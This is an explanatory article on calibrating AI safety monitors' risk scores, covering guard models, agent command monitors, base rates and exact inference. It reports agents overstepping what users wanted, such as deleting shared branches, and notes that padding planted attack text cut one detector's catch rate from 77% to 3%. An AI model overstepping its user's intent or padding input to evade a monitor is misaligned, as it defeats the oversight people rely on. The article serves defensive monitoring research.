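# Exact probabilistic reasoning and the risk estimates of AI safety monitors

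## Monitor scores, probabilities of harm and exact inference

An AI safety monitor watches an AI model's inputs, outputs, internal activations or actions and rates how dangerous they are. Developers run monitors because training does not reliably remove unsafe behaviour, and much of that behaviour only appears once people use the model. Some monitors are guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Others are activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Agent monitors read records of what agents do. An agent is a model that pursues a task on its own by calling tools such as a command line, a browser or a mail client.

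Almost all monitors produce a risk score, a number that rises with suspected danger. The score often lies between 0 and 1, so it looks like a probability of harm, but usually nobody has established that it is one. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a guard model typically produces its score. The model gives one weight to the word "safe" and another to the word "unsafe", and a formula rescales the two so that they add up to one. The formula makes any pair of weights look like probabilities. Finding out whether nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 are harmful requires data, and the answer matters a good deal when the score is used to decide whether to halt a program or wake an engineer.

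### A command waiting for permission

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and prepares a command to delete them. Before the command runs, a monitor has to allow it, block it, or escalate it to a check that uses more resources, such as a stronger model or a human reviewer.

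Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's incident log and describes the monitor that handles such commands in Claude Code, its coding agent. The system does not check harmless operations such as reading files. Commands that could do real damage go to a language model, which first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If the quick answer is to block, the model reconsiders the case with step-by-step reasoning. In this example, it blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent receives the refusal and looks for another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the human.

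Other monitors work after the fact. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews a session after it ends, assigns it a category and severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people. It cannot stop the deletion, but it can limit the consequences.

Anthropic tested its monitor on 10,000 real commands from its own employees and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The monitor's quick first answer alone blocked 8.5% of the benign commands and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. Adding the second look reduced the share of benign commands blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of bad ones missed to 17%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands,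 while the monitor blocked 89% of them.

Each of these figures is a rate either among commands already known to be dangerous or among commands already known to be safe. A reviewer looking at a blocked command needs the probability that it is dangerous, and deriving that from these rates takes some care.

### Ranking, calibration and guaranteed error rates

A score can rank harmful cases above safe ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn safe one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and coin-flipping has 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squeezing them all into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 without changing their order would leave it the same.

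A monitor can rank cases well and still be a poor alarm, because an alarm needs a threshold, and the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including the many that nobody would use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) describes an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

Calibration asks more of the number itself. Write $Y=1$ for a harmful case and $p$ for the reported probability of harm. The monitor is calibrated if

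$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid \text{reported probability}=p)=p$$

for every value $p$ that it reports. Of the cases rated 10%, about 10% turn out harmful. With such a number a user can compare risks across situations and weigh them against costs, which a bare ranking does not allow.

A guaranteed error rate is a property of the threshold more than of the score. For example, the guarantee might be that the monitor flags at most 5% of safe cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weaker form, which holds on average over the calibration sets that could have been drawn, from a stronger one, which holds for all but a small chosen fraction of those sets. A very poor monitor can meet either form, since flagging 5% of all cases at random is enough. The guarantee limits how often safe cases raise an alarm, but it doesn't establish how often alarms are right.

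### Measuring calibration on ten cases

The most common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar probability. In each bin it compares the average prediction $\bar p_m$ with the observed share of harmful cases $\bar y_m$, and it weights the gap by the number of cases $n_m$ in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_m-\bar p_m\bigr|$$

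Work on guard models often applies the formula to the model's confidence in the label it chose, so a response rated 3% likely to be unsafe counts as a "safe" verdict with 97% confidence.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

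In a hypothetical example, three monitors rate ten commands. Two commands are harmful, two look suspicious but are safe, and six are plainly safe, so the base rate (the share of all monitored cases that are harmful) is 0.2. Each distinct rating gets its own bin.

| Monitor | 2 harmful | 2 suspicious, safe | 6 plainly safe | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 |
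| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Monitor A always reports the base rate, 20%. Two of the ten commands it rates are harmful, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help in choosing which command to stop. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) makes the same point in general terms. Monitor B is also calibrated, but it narrows the danger to four commands and clears the other six.

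Monitor C ranks both harmful commands above all the safe ones, and a threshold of 0.7 would stop only the harmful ones. But its scores are very poorly calibrated as probabilities. It rates the eight safe commands at 60%, which contributes $0.8\times0.6=0.48$ to the ECE, and the two harmful ones at 90%, which adds $0.2\times0.1=0.02$. Its Brier score is worse than monitor A's.

A classical result by Murphy explains the pattern: the Brier score equals a calibration term, minus a resolution term that rewards separating risky cases from safe ones, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the base rate. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses this decomposition for language models that judge safety. For monitor A the sum is $0-0+0.16$, for B it is $0-0.06+0.16$, and for C it is $0.29-0.16+0.16$. C's only problem is calibration, which someone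 with enough labelled cases could fix by mapping 0.9 to 1 and 0.6 to 0. Remapping cannot make A separate risky cases from safe ones, because A gives every case the same score.

The uncertainty term, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, is also the Brier score of always reporting the base rate $\bar y$. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measures forecasts by how much they improve on that score. When 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, always reporting the base rate scores about 0.001, so a tiny Brier score is not evidence of a good monitor.

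The ECE varies with the number and placement of the bins, sometimes enough to change which method scores best, as Lin and colleagues point out. Pooling results across benchmarks can also hide calibration errors. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model trained specifically to return calibrated probabilities, on 44 benchmarks of alignment failures such as deception and prompt injection. Jev ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.886, and its ECE pooled over the benchmarks was low, at 0.047. The median ECE within a single benchmark was 0.168, compared with the 0.074 that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance alone. The pooled ECE was lower because Jev's average probability was above the actual share of failures on some benchmarks and below it on others, and these errors offset each other.

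### Rare harm and the base rate

How common harm is turns out to matter enormously. Take a monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of safe ones, and run a million commands past it. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, there are 1,000 harmful commands, of which the monitor flags 900. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones. A flagged command therefore has a chance of $900/10{,}890$, or 8.3%, of being harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor flags 90 harmful commands and 9,999 safe ones, and the chance drops to 0.9%. With base rate $\pi$, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the general formula is

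$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Statisticians call the observed counterpart of this quantity precision, the share of flags that are right. The same calculation is perhaps easier to remember in terms of odds. A flag from this monitor multiplies the odds of harm by $0.9/0.01=90$, which is strong evidence, but it raises starting odds of 1 to 999 only to about 1 to 11. At that base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.09% for a flagged command to be more likely harmful than safe.

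Anthropic reports that its monitor catches 83% of harmful commands and blocks 0.4% of benign ones. If we again assume that 1 in 1,000 commands is harmful, the formula gives a probability of about 17% that a blocked command is harmful, so roughly five in six blocks would hit a harmless command. This is tolerable in Claude Code, where the agent usually only has to retry once after a false alarm. It would be less tolerable if a reviewer had to check every block, so the right threshold depends on the consequences of both kinds of mistake.

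Published evaluations tend to hide the effect because attacks are common in their test sets. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. In their own tests, a simple trained detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, or twelve false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the formula gave a precision of 0.4%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a failure detector with a precision of 97% to 99% on a test set in which 87% of the runs had failed. It calculates that at a 10% false-alarm rate, the precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

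Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. They ran it with two different language models on the AgentDojo benchmark. The two versions had nearly the same AUROC, 0.930 and 0.934, but the first flagged 17.3% of benign sessions and the second flagged 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, this meant a precision of 9.6% for the first and 32% for the second. On their other benchmark, AgentDrift, the second version's precision was only 5.4%.

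The formula assumes that $d$ and $f$ stay fixed as $\pi$ changes, but $f$ depends on the kinds of safe cases that occur. The simple detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when the safe traffic consisted of ordinary sessions and 3.9% when it consisted of the harder ones.

Different kinds of harm also have different base rates. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the rate at which models fail to refuse harmful requests by how often such requests occur in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, the failure rate was about four times as high for sexual content as for self-harm (30% against 8%). After weighting by frequency, the figure for sexual content was more than four hundred times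 as high. A single score that covers both categories therefore can't be read as the same risk in each.

When harm is rare, the ECE can also be low even though a monitor's alarms are badly calibrated. Suppose the 90%-and-1% monitor reports 0.99 for everything it flags and the correct tiny probability for everything else. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, each alarm overstates the probability of harm by about 91 percentage points. But alarms are only 1.1% of all cases, so the ECE is about 0.01, which most readers would take for excellent calibration. Decisions about escalation depend on calibration for cases near and above the threshold.

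### What "exact" means

The 8.3% is a result of exact inference, meaning that it follows from the stated model without approximation. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) reduces probabilistic reasoning to two rules, and the base-rate calculation uses both. The sum rule adds up the probabilities of the unobserved possibilities, so the chance of a flag is the chance of "flagged and harmful" plus the chance of "flagged and safe". The product rule conditions on what has been observed, so dividing the chance of "flagged and harmful" by the chance of a flag gives the probability of harm given a flag.

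With one signal, this is simple arithmetic. With 30 yes-or-no signals, a complete table of the combinations has over a billion rows, and each additional signal doubles the number of rows. Peharz notes that inference is NP-hard in almost all probabilistic models, which means roughly that no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. People therefore often use random sampling or simplified formulas and accept some error. Probabilistic circuits, which Peharz studies, avoid the problem by allowing only model structures in which the sums stay manageable.

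Exact inference doesn't make the model correct. If the monitor's real false-alarm rate is 2% and someone enters 1%, the calculation still returns 8.3% when the right answer is 4.3%. Wrong assumptions about how signals relate to one another can cause much larger errors. Suppose a second monitor, with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, flags the same command. If the two monitors err independently, the second flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90 again, and the probability rises from 8.3% to 89%. If the second monitor is effectively a copy of the first, the probability stays at 8.3%. Both answers are exact, and choosing between them requires knowing how the monitors' errors are related. Peharz states that circuits are themselves approximations of reality, and that the restrictions that keep them tractable also limit which distributions they can represent compactly.

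### Where a risk estimate can go wrong

Between a dangerous command and the number on a reviewer's screen there are six places for error.

1. The definition and labels of harm. A monitor can only be right relative to somebody's labels. Guo and colleagues traced some of Jev's confident "errors" to faulty labels in three benchmarks. On a fourth, two language models judging with the same official prompt agreed hardly more often than chance.
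2. The inputs. Anthropic withholds the results of tool calls from its command monitor so that planted text cannot sway it, and the price is that the monitor cannot tell whether an agent looked up a job number or made it up. Attackers may also control part of the input. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text an attacker had planted, the share of attacks that their simple detector caught fell from 77% to 3%.
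3. The model. This covers every assumption that links the inputs to harm, such as the independence of two monitors' errors.
4. The computation. Sampling and simplified formulas bring in error here, and exact inference removes it. It does nothing for the other five.
5. The data used for calibration. They may be too few or unrepresentative. Anthropic's 17% miss rate rests on 52 actions, so about nine misses, and a standard 95% interval around it runs from roughly 9% to 30%.
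6. The change from test to use. When Abbasi and colleagues moved their simple detector to a kind of work missing from its training data, its false-alarm rate rose from between 12% and 32% to between 50% and 72%, with the threshold unchanged.

Researchers have tried three main ways to make risk scores more rigorous. Tractable probabilistic models, such as probabilistic circuits, have a restricted structure that lets a computer calculate certain probabilities exactly in reasonable time. Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to set a threshold on an existing score with a guaranteed average error rate. The guarantee requires the held-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Bayesian inference assigns probabilities to competing hypotheses and updates them with data to produce a posterior. Ensembles approximate it by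 training several models for the same task and treating their disagreement as uncertainty.

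## An audit of the confidence of nine guard models

Before a guard model writes its one-word verdict, it computes a weight, called a logit, for every word it could produce. The usual score keeps only the logits of "unsafe" and "safe", written $z_u$ and $z_s$, and rescales them:

$$p(\text{unsafe})=\frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

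### Why training on labels does not produce frequencies

Training penalizes the guard by $-\log p$ on each labelled conversation, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct label. With unlimited data, the average penalty is lowest when the probability given to each label equals that label's true frequency among such conversations, so one might expect training to produce a calibrated guard without any extra step.

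Real training sets are finite, and a large model can learn to classify nearly all of its examples correctly. It can then lower the penalty further by widening the gaps. Increasing a gap from 5 to 10 raises the stated probability from 99.3% to 99.995% without correcting any verdicts. The frequencies the model learns are also those of the training mixture, which developers often balance on purpose.

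Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) give a further reason in *Safety Reconstructed*. The penalty falls on one word, and any feature that separates the two classes in the training data is enough to avoid it, including a suspicious phrase. When they revealed prompts to several guards a little at a time, the scores often jumped from low to near certainty at a single fragment, such as "credit card details", whatever the rest of the prompt was about.

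### The 2024 audit

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine openly available guard models on twelve datasets. Six of the guards judge both prompts and responses: three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, two versions of Nvidia's Aegis guard, and WildGuard. The other three, MD-Judge and two classifiers from the HarmBench project, judge only responses. The guards sort harm into different categories, so the researchers compared them only on their binary verdicts. They measured the ECE of each guard's confidence in its chosen label, using 15 bins.

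WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The highest averages were about 28% for both tasks. Each guard's ECE also varied widely between datasets, with WildGuard's ranging from 4.4% to 33.8%.

For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most confidences were between 90% and 100%, well above the guards' accuracy. The Aegis guards and MD-Judge had less extreme confidences. In the Llama Guard family, most mistakes were unsafe content labeled safe. On BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses with human labels, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe responses and flagged only 4% of the safe ones. A system that escalates only low-confidence verdicts would therefore let through many unsafe responses that this guard confidently labels safe.

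### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar response models

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On a HarmBench set of such prompts, the ECE of the six prompt guards ranged from 34.9% to 69.3%. WildGuard had the lowest ECE, and its F1 on these prompts was 92.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of harmful cases caught, so it depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls.

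The combination suggests that WildGuard was usually right but underconfident. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, whatever the mix of cases. Even if every wrong verdict had carried 100% confidence, the mistakes could have added only 13.4 points to the ECE. If both figures describe the same verdicts, the rest must come from correct verdicts, whose confidence averaged 75% at most. So WildGuard probably recognised most of the attacks but scored many of them as close calls. This would send a lot of correct verdicts to reviewers.

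Calibration on responses also depended on which model had written them. Liu and colleagues split the jailbreak set by response model and found that the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar, another open model. They attribute the gap to Llama Guard's training on responses from Meta's own models, since models from other developers refuse, hedge and comply in different styles. This can't be the full explanation, because WildGuard was trained on responses from many models and its ECE still ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. The subsets contain only 33 to 69 responses each, so chance accounts for part of the spread.

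Calibration also depends on how difficult the responses are to classify. All nine guards had an ECE of 0.0% on GPT-4's responses, because these were plain refusals of the attacks and therefore easy to classify.

Another problem is that some guards judge the prompt when they should be judging the response. Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a single space, which is harmless whatever the user asked. The three Llama Guards gave it an average "safe" probability of 62% to 63% after safe prompts, but only 16% to 29% after unsafe ones. Lek and colleagues ran a similar test on newer guards, attaching the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, for 250 pairs. Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts. The rates for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, hardly differed.

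### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair leaves the guard as it is and adjusts its scores afterwards. Temperature scaling divides both logits by a number $T$ before applying the formula:

$$p_T(\text{unsafe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)/T}}$$

To choose $T$, one tries different values on labelled cases that the guard was not trained on and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct label. A $T$ above 1 pulls all scores towards 50%, but none crosses it, so the verdicts stay the same.

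A temperature measures how overconfident a guard was on one particular set of cases. For example, a guard might report 95% confidence, a gap of 3, on a dataset where only 80% of such verdicts are right. A confidence of 80% corresponds to a gap of 1.39, so the right temperature is $3/1.39\approx2.2$. If the guard is then used on a dataset where 95% of those verdicts are right, its original score is correct and the rescaled score is 15 points too low.

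Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which many safe prompts resemble dangerous ones, and applied it to every dataset. For the original Llama Guard, this cut the ECE on XSTest from 20.5% to 9.4%, but the average over all prompt sets fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. Temperature scaling helped more consistently on responses, where the average ECE fell by between 0.5 and 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards. It rose only for MD-Judge, the best calibrated of the nine, from 11.4% to 14.5%.

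Fitting the temperature on data similar to the test data worked better. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from the training part of WildGuardMix, a large moderation dataset, lowered the original Llama Guard's ECE on that dataset's test prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the temperature fitted on XSTest lowered it only to 26.0%. For Llama Guard 3 on responses, the XSTest temperature raised the ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, and the WildGuardMix temperature lowered it to 8.6%.

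### Contextual calibration

Temperature scaling stretches or shrinks the gap between the logits, but it can't correct a constant bias towards one label. Contextual calibration is meant to correct that bias and needs no labelled data. It first records the probabilities the guard gives to "safe" and "unsafe" for an input without content, such as a single space. For each real input, it then divides each label's probability by the one recorded for that label and rescales the results to add up to one. This adds the same constant to the gap for every input.

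The constant can be large. Llama Guard 2 rates a single space as 98.9% safe and 1.1% unsafe. If it rates a real prompt as 2% unsafe, the correction gives $0.02/0.011=1.82$ for "unsafe" and $0.98/0.989=0.99$ for "safe", which rescale to 65% unsafe and 35% safe. The correction changes the verdict from safe to unsafe, as it does for every prompt rated between 1.1% and 50% unsafe.

The method treats a 50–50 rating of an empty input as neutral. But an empty prompt really is safe, and a guard that rates it so has made no mistake. For guards like Llama Guard 2, the correction is in effect a strong push towards "unsafe", and one would expect it to help mainly where unsafe prompts are common. The audit's figures, arranged by the share of unsafe prompts, largely bear this out:

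| Prompt set | Share unsafe | Llama Guard 2: ECE before and after | WildGuard: ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 15.9% → 22.8% | 19.8% → 39.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 13.7% → 39.4% | 33.8% → 58.7% |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 26.8% → 15.3% | 19.7% → 18.6% |
| XSTest | 44% | 12.2% → 13.7% | 5.0% → 25.5% |
| Aegis | 65% | 34.7% → 18.8% | 12.0% → 26.5% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 26.5% → 15.0% | 4.4% → 0.2% |
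| HarmBench | 100% | 30.3% → 14.8% | 6.3% → 0.1% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that contextual calibration works well for prompts. It lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards, but by less than three points each, and the average favours this kind of correction because two of the seven datasets contain only unsafe prompts. On responses, it often made calibration worse, and MD-Judge's average ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length of the conversations, which makes an empty input a poor guide to the guard's bias.

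### Guard models in 2026

Lek and colleagues compared thirteen guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. LLaDA-Guard builds on a masked diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides about 15% of the prompt or response and calculates how probable the hidden words are if the text is labelled "unsafe" and if it is labelled "safe", averaging over three random choices of hidden words. Its score uses the difference between the two log-probabilities in place of the gap between logits.

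Bayes' rule connects this difference to a probability of harm. For a text $x$ and a base rate $\pi$,

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{safe}\mid x)}=\log\frac{\Pr(x\mid\text{unsafe})}{\Pr(x\mid\text{safe})}+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The rule is exact, but LLaDA-Guard estimates the first term on the right and drops the second by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If 1 text in 1,000 is unsafe, a reported 99% probability that a text is unsafe should be about 9%, even if the estimate of the first term is correct.

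The table gives averages over the seven datasets for five of the guards. Log loss is the average penalty $-\log p$, which is largest for confident mistakes.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.75% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.51% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 10.91% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.74% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.84% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

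Llama Guard 4 is newer than Llama Guard 3 but worse on all three measures, and its log loss suggests that it made some mistakes with extremely high confidence. LLaDA-Guard's lead in ECE over Llama Guard 3 is small and depends on the choice of datasets, because its ECE was much lower on BeaverTails (14.2% against 26.6%) but much higher on OpenAI Moderation (16.0% against 7.1%). It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from the new scoring method. When Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict the verdict word directly, its ranking and F1 got worse, but they did not compare the calibration of the two versions.

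These figures are not good evidence of progress since 2024, when no guard averaged below 11%, because the two studies got different results for the same guard. Llama Guard 3's ECE on XSTest was 13.9% in the first study and 7.7% in the second, and on ToxicChat it was 14.5% and 7.7%. The guard had not changed, so the difference must come from how the two teams ran and scored it. Figures for Qwen3Guard's smallest version differ even more. On OpenAI Moderation, Lek and colleagues measured 28.8% with the guard in its "strict" mode, while *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5%.

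Pham and colleagues focused mainly on formats absent from the guards' training, such as records of agents using tools, or conversations to be judged against a policy supplied by the user. Every openly available guard they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one of three such benchmarks. The small Qwen3Guard, which stayed below 10% on ordinary prompts and responses, had an ECE between 39% and 49% on all three. This matters for monitoring agents, because a guard built for chat may be given input quite unlike a chat.

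The paper's own guard, UniGuard, was trained on 1,000 cases that a language model had rewritten in several formats. Training penalised the guard whenever its confidence in one format differed much from the probability it gave the correct label in the others, and penalised overconfidence more heavily. This penalty reduced the average ECE on the three benchmarks from 30% to 7.9%. Temperature scaling fitted on the familiar formats reached only 18.5%, and contextual calibration 15.3%.

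They also chose a confidence threshold meant to let the guard decide at least 80% of cases alone and escalate the rest. On the new formats, the version without the penalty decided only 34% to 42% of cases, and the full version decided 73% to 78%. The version without the penalty was more accurate on the cases it decided, as expected when a guard decides only the easy ones, but it would have sent more than half of all cases to reviewers.

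*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a guard that reasons step by step before giving a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. Perhaps this is because the reasoning has already settled the verdict by the time the model writes it, so the verdict's probability mostly reflects agreement with that reasoning. Temperature scaling is unlikely to help much when nearly all the scores are the same two numbers. Na's own guard, which gives a verdict without reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5%.

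Another approach is to train a second model to estimate whether the guard's verdict is correct, instead of using the guard's own score. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman tried this in *CorrectGuard* (2026) with three guards and 13 datasets, always testing on a dataset the second model had not seen. The estimates ranked verdicts usefully, with an AUROC of up to 0.78, but the best ECE was about 21%. They advise against treating the estimates as accuracy in production. Guards are no better calibrated on responses that are still being written. In *ProbGuard* (2026), Huang, Yao and colleagues measured ECEs of 23% to 42% for Llama Guard 3 when it had to predict how such responses would turn out.

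### What the benchmarks count as harm

In all of these studies, "harmful" means that a text is labelled "unsafe" in a benchmark. Lek and colleagues, for example, merged the labels for toxic content, policy violations and requests that a model should refuse into that one class. A guard calibrated on such data predicts how annotators would label a text, which is related to, but different from, the damage the text might do. Few annotators could say whether a set of instructions would work or whether anyone would follow them.

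The base rates are just as artificial. Some datasets are half unsafe by design, and others contain only one class. This affects even which guard ranks best. Removing the two all-unsafe datasets from the 2024 audit raises WildGuard's average ECE on prompts from 14.4% to 18.1% and puts the more permissive of the two Aegis guards first, at 15.5%. ToxicChat, which contains real user prompts to a public chatbot, is probably the closest to ordinary traffic, although 13% of its prompts are toxic. There, the permissive Aegis guard had an ECE of 8.2% and WildGuard 19.8%.

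## R²-Guard: safety rules combined by exact inference

Many moderation systems have a separate detector for each category of harm, such as self-harm or sexual content. A simple way to combine the detectors is to take the highest score, but this gives a prompt that scores 0.45 in three categories the same rating as one that scores 0.45 in a single category and 0 in the others. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, July 2024) proposes using probabilistic inference instead. People write rules about how the categories relate to each other and to the overall verdict, and the monitor uses the rules and the scores to calculate a probability that the prompt is unsafe.

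### Weighted rules and possible worlds

R²-Guard works with $n$ statements about a prompt $x$. The first $n-1$ concern categories, such as "this is about self-harm", and the last is "this is unsafe". Detectors supply a score $p_i$ for each statement. Direct rules connect a category to the "unsafe" statement, as in "self-harm implies unsafe". Indirect rules connect categories to each other, as in "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm". Each rule has a weight $w$ that represents its importance.

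Statements and weighted rules of this kind form a Markov logic network. It assigns a value to every possible world, meaning every way of making the $n$ statements true or false. A world that breaks a rule remains possible, but it counts for $e^{w}$ times less than it would if it obeyed the rule. For a world $\mu$, in which $\mu_i$ is 1 if statement $i$ is true and 0 if it is false, R²-Guard's factor function is

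$$F(\mu\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(p_i\mu_i+(1-p_i)(1-\mu_i)\bigr)\,\exp\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{L}w_j\,\mathbf{1}[\mu\text{ obeys rule }j]\Bigr)$$

The product takes $p_i$ for each true statement and $1-p_i$ for each false one. The exponential adds up the weights of the rules that the world obeys. The probability of harm is the share of the total that belongs to worlds in which "unsafe" is true:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{\mu:\,\mu_n=1}F(\mu\mid x)}{\sum_{\mu}F(\mu\mid x)}$$

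Suppose a self-harm detector scores a prompt 0.6, the general "unsafe" detector scores it 0.4, and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe", with a weight of 2. Of the four possible worlds, only the one where the prompt is self-harm but not unsafe breaks the rule.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Product of scores | Rule factor | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | $e^2$ = 7.39 | 1.77 |
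| false | true | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 7.39 | 1.18 |
| true | false | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| true | true | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 7.39 | 1.77 |

The four values add up to 5.09, and the two unsafe worlds account for 2.96 of that, so the probability of "unsafe" is 0.58. The rule also lowers the probability of self-harm from 0.6 to 0.42. The detectors' original estimates were inconsistent, since self-harm can't be more probable than "unsafe" if all self-harm is unsafe. Inference adjusts both estimates by an amount that depends on the rule's weight. With a weight of 0, the probability of "unsafe" would stay at 0.4, and with an unbreakable rule it would be 0.625.

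### Counting the same evidence twice

When all the rules are direct, the sum over worlds simplifies. In every unsafe world, all the rules hold. In a safe world, a rule holds only if its category is false. Dividing one sum by the other gives the odds of harm:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{safe}\mid x)}=\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{1-p_i\,(1-e^{-w_i})}$$

In the example, the self-harm detector multiplies the odds by 2.08, which takes them from 0.67 to 1.39, or a probability of 0.58.

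A second self-harm detector that repeats the first, with the same score and the same rule, adds no information about the prompt. But it multiplies the odds by 2.08 again, which raises the probability to 0.74. A third copy would raise it to 0.86. The inference is exact each time. The error comes from multiplying the scores, which is correct only if the detectors' statements are independent of each other apart from the rules.

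Another problem with the formula is that a category detector can raise the odds through a direct rule but can't lower them, because no factor in the product is below 1 when the weights are positive. Ten detectors that each score 0.05, all with rules of weight 2, would lift the general detector's 0.4 to 0.51. This would change the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" even though every category score is very low. Indirect rules can lower the odds, and smaller weights reduce the effect.

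Overlap between detectors is a realistic concern for R²-Guard because it takes its scores from three existing moderation systems, all built to find much the same kinds of harm. The scores are also doubtful as probabilities, since one of the systems is the original Llama Guard, whose ECE on prompts averaged 28.5% in the 2024 audit.

Researchers disagree about the independence assumption in neurosymbolic AI, the wider field that combines neural networks with logical rules. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that the assumption biases networks trained with such rules towards overconfidence. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, replied that the overconfidence comes from misapplying the method.

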